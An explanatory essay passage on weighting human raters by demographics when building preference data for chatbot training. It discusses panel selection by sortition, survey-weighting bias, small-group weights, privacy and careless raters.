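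Sana and colleagues attribute the gains to better representation of the public, but the large gap between their two methods casts doubt on this. Both methods aim for the same demographic mix, so if that mix were the main cause, the Soft Panel should have gained nearly as much as the Hard Panel. The two best versions also had the least data. All versions got the same number of updates, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each of its 5,737 pairs about 20 times, while the all-raters model was trained on each of its pairs twice. When the researchers shortened training so that the models' parameters moved equally far, the order held and the gaps shrank only slightly, but the Hard Panel model was still trained on each pair about 12 times. The five versions didn't include a panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would have shown how much of the gain came simply from training repeatedly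 on a small set.

The Soft Panel's small gain could come from the demographic weights or from giving every rater equal weight before applying them. The all-raters model counted every pair equally, so raters who contributed more pairs had more influence.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part in PRISM from the US, and 27 took part from the UK. A British Protestant pensioner could fill a place meant for an American one. The sample that was actually American did worse than this mixed panel when judged against an American constitution, so the result is harder to attribute to American values.

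### What one draw leaves uncertain

The margins of error in the table's last column, about ±0.02, come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings. They don't reflect the chance that a different panel would have produced a different model. If opinion in the pool is evenly split, the share of a 145-person panel that prefers A will typically be off by about 4 points. A group with 5% of the population gets exactly seven members under the quota, and the share of them that prefers A will typically be off by about 19 points.

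The proof that the two losses agree on average over all the panels in the lottery doesn't show whether the lottery improves training or whether these 145 people happened to suit the test. It doesn't show how far a single panel's loss can be from the average, and it averages losses, not trained models. To find out, the researchers would need to train on several panels and compare the results.

LEXIMIN optimizes only each person's chance of selection, and it can make those chances as equal as possible with a small number of panels. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, examined the consequences in data from 86 real assembly lotteries. They removed the quota for one trait at a time, such as age, and checked how often the drawn panel would still have met it. In many cases, no panel in LEXIMIN's lottery met the removed quota. Its panels also had fewer distinct combinations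 of traits.

Their alternative spreads the lottery over as many panels as possible. In its simplest form, it gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance, as if the organisers kept drawing people at random until a valid panel came up. It can also keep each person's chance of selection the same as under LEXIMIN, and its panels then had about 10% more distinct combinations than LEXIMIN's. A developer who wants to train on one panel therefore has a good reason to use it. The Soft Panel doesn't depend on which panel is drawn, because it uses only each person's chance of selection.

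### How much bias remains

Weighting by demographics can leave most of a sample's bias in place. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) of the Pew Research Center compared more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels, all with the same demographic quotas, against 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best weighting method they tested reduced this to about 6 points, removing about 30% of the bias.

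The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of statistical method. Weighting on political traits, such as party and voter registration, as well as demographics cut the average error by 1.4 points more than weighting on demographics alone. No elaborate method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. On questions about political engagement, where the raw error was 22.3 points, demographic weights removed 2.9 points and weights that included politics removed 11.7. Increasing the number of interviews from 2,000 to 8,000 shrank the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias after raking stayed at 6.3 points.

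For judgements of chatbots, the equivalent of party membership might be how much someone trusts AI or how often they use it. No census measures either of these, so a developer would need a good separate survey to weight raters by them.

Weighting can make an estimate worse. In the example with 100 raters, it lowered the estimate of support for A from 62% to 50% because only 30% of the older raters preferred A. Suppose the older people who join online panels are unusual, and 60% of older people in general prefer A. True support is then 65%, and weighting has moved the estimate further from the true value.

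At other times, weighting is unnecessary. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between possible actions in everyday situations, and their tendencies were consistent across nationality, age and gender. Weighting by those traits would have reduced precision and changed the results little. But Petrova and colleagues found that chatbot preferences differed clearly by age. One Mistral model ranked second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A developer can check for such differences before deciding what to weight by.

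### Groups with too few raters

Large weights make results unreliable when a group has very few members. If half the population is older but the sample has 99 younger raters and one older one, the older rater would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 4. One person's ratings would then determine half the result. Capping the weight at 10 raises the effective sample size to 29, but older people then count for 17% of the result instead of half.

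Such small groups are common in real data. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares language models' judgements with those of different demographic groups, and many of its items had only one Black or Asian annotator. When the researchers kept one random judgement per group for each item, the differences in how well the base models matched each group shrank substantially, because most of the apparent differences had come from the number of annotators.

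Petrova and colleagues avoid extreme weights by weighting a statistical model's estimates instead of the raters. Their model gives each chatbot an overall skill θ, plus an adjustment u for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. It pulls an adjustment towards zero unless the data clearly support it, so a handful of raters can't move it far. Census shares then determine how much each adjustment counts:

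population score = θ + (1/√3) × (average u for age + average u for ethnicity + average u for politics)

The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The model works with small groups, but it adds the effect of each trait separately. If older Black voters differ from what the separate effects of their age, ethnicity and politics would predict, the model does not capture that difference.

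How well a sample appears to match a population also depends on which population figures are used. Song and Hong compared the same million fictional Korean profiles with two sets of official statistics on sex, age and province. A subgroup's share could be off by up to 1.81 percentage points against the population register for April 2026, and by up to 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. That difference is small beside the errors Pew found, but a developer should still state the source and date of the population figures.

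### Private traits and careless answers

All of these corrections require raters to disclose personal details, and some raters give false ones. Few preference datasets include such details, which is partly why Sana and colleagues used PRISM. Collecting more traits can improve the weights, but it also makes raters easier to identify. In a pool of 1,394 people, a combination of religion, ethnicity, marital status, education, employment, gender and age may well describe only one person. Even publishing the weights could reveal that a rater belongs to a rare group.

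Weights also cannot correct insincere judgements. Suppose half of the 20 older raters click at random. Each of those clicks counts four times as much as a younger rater's considered choice. The older group's support for A then appears to be 40% instead of 30%, and the weighted total becomes 55% instead of 50%.

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) argues that only removing such respondents may make matters worse, and that both problems should be corrected together. In this example, removing the ten careless raters would restore the 50% if the ten who remain are typical of older people. But each remaining older rater would need a weight of 4.5, and the effective sample size would drop from 64 to about 36. Replacing the careless raters with ten older people who read the answers would bring it back to 64.
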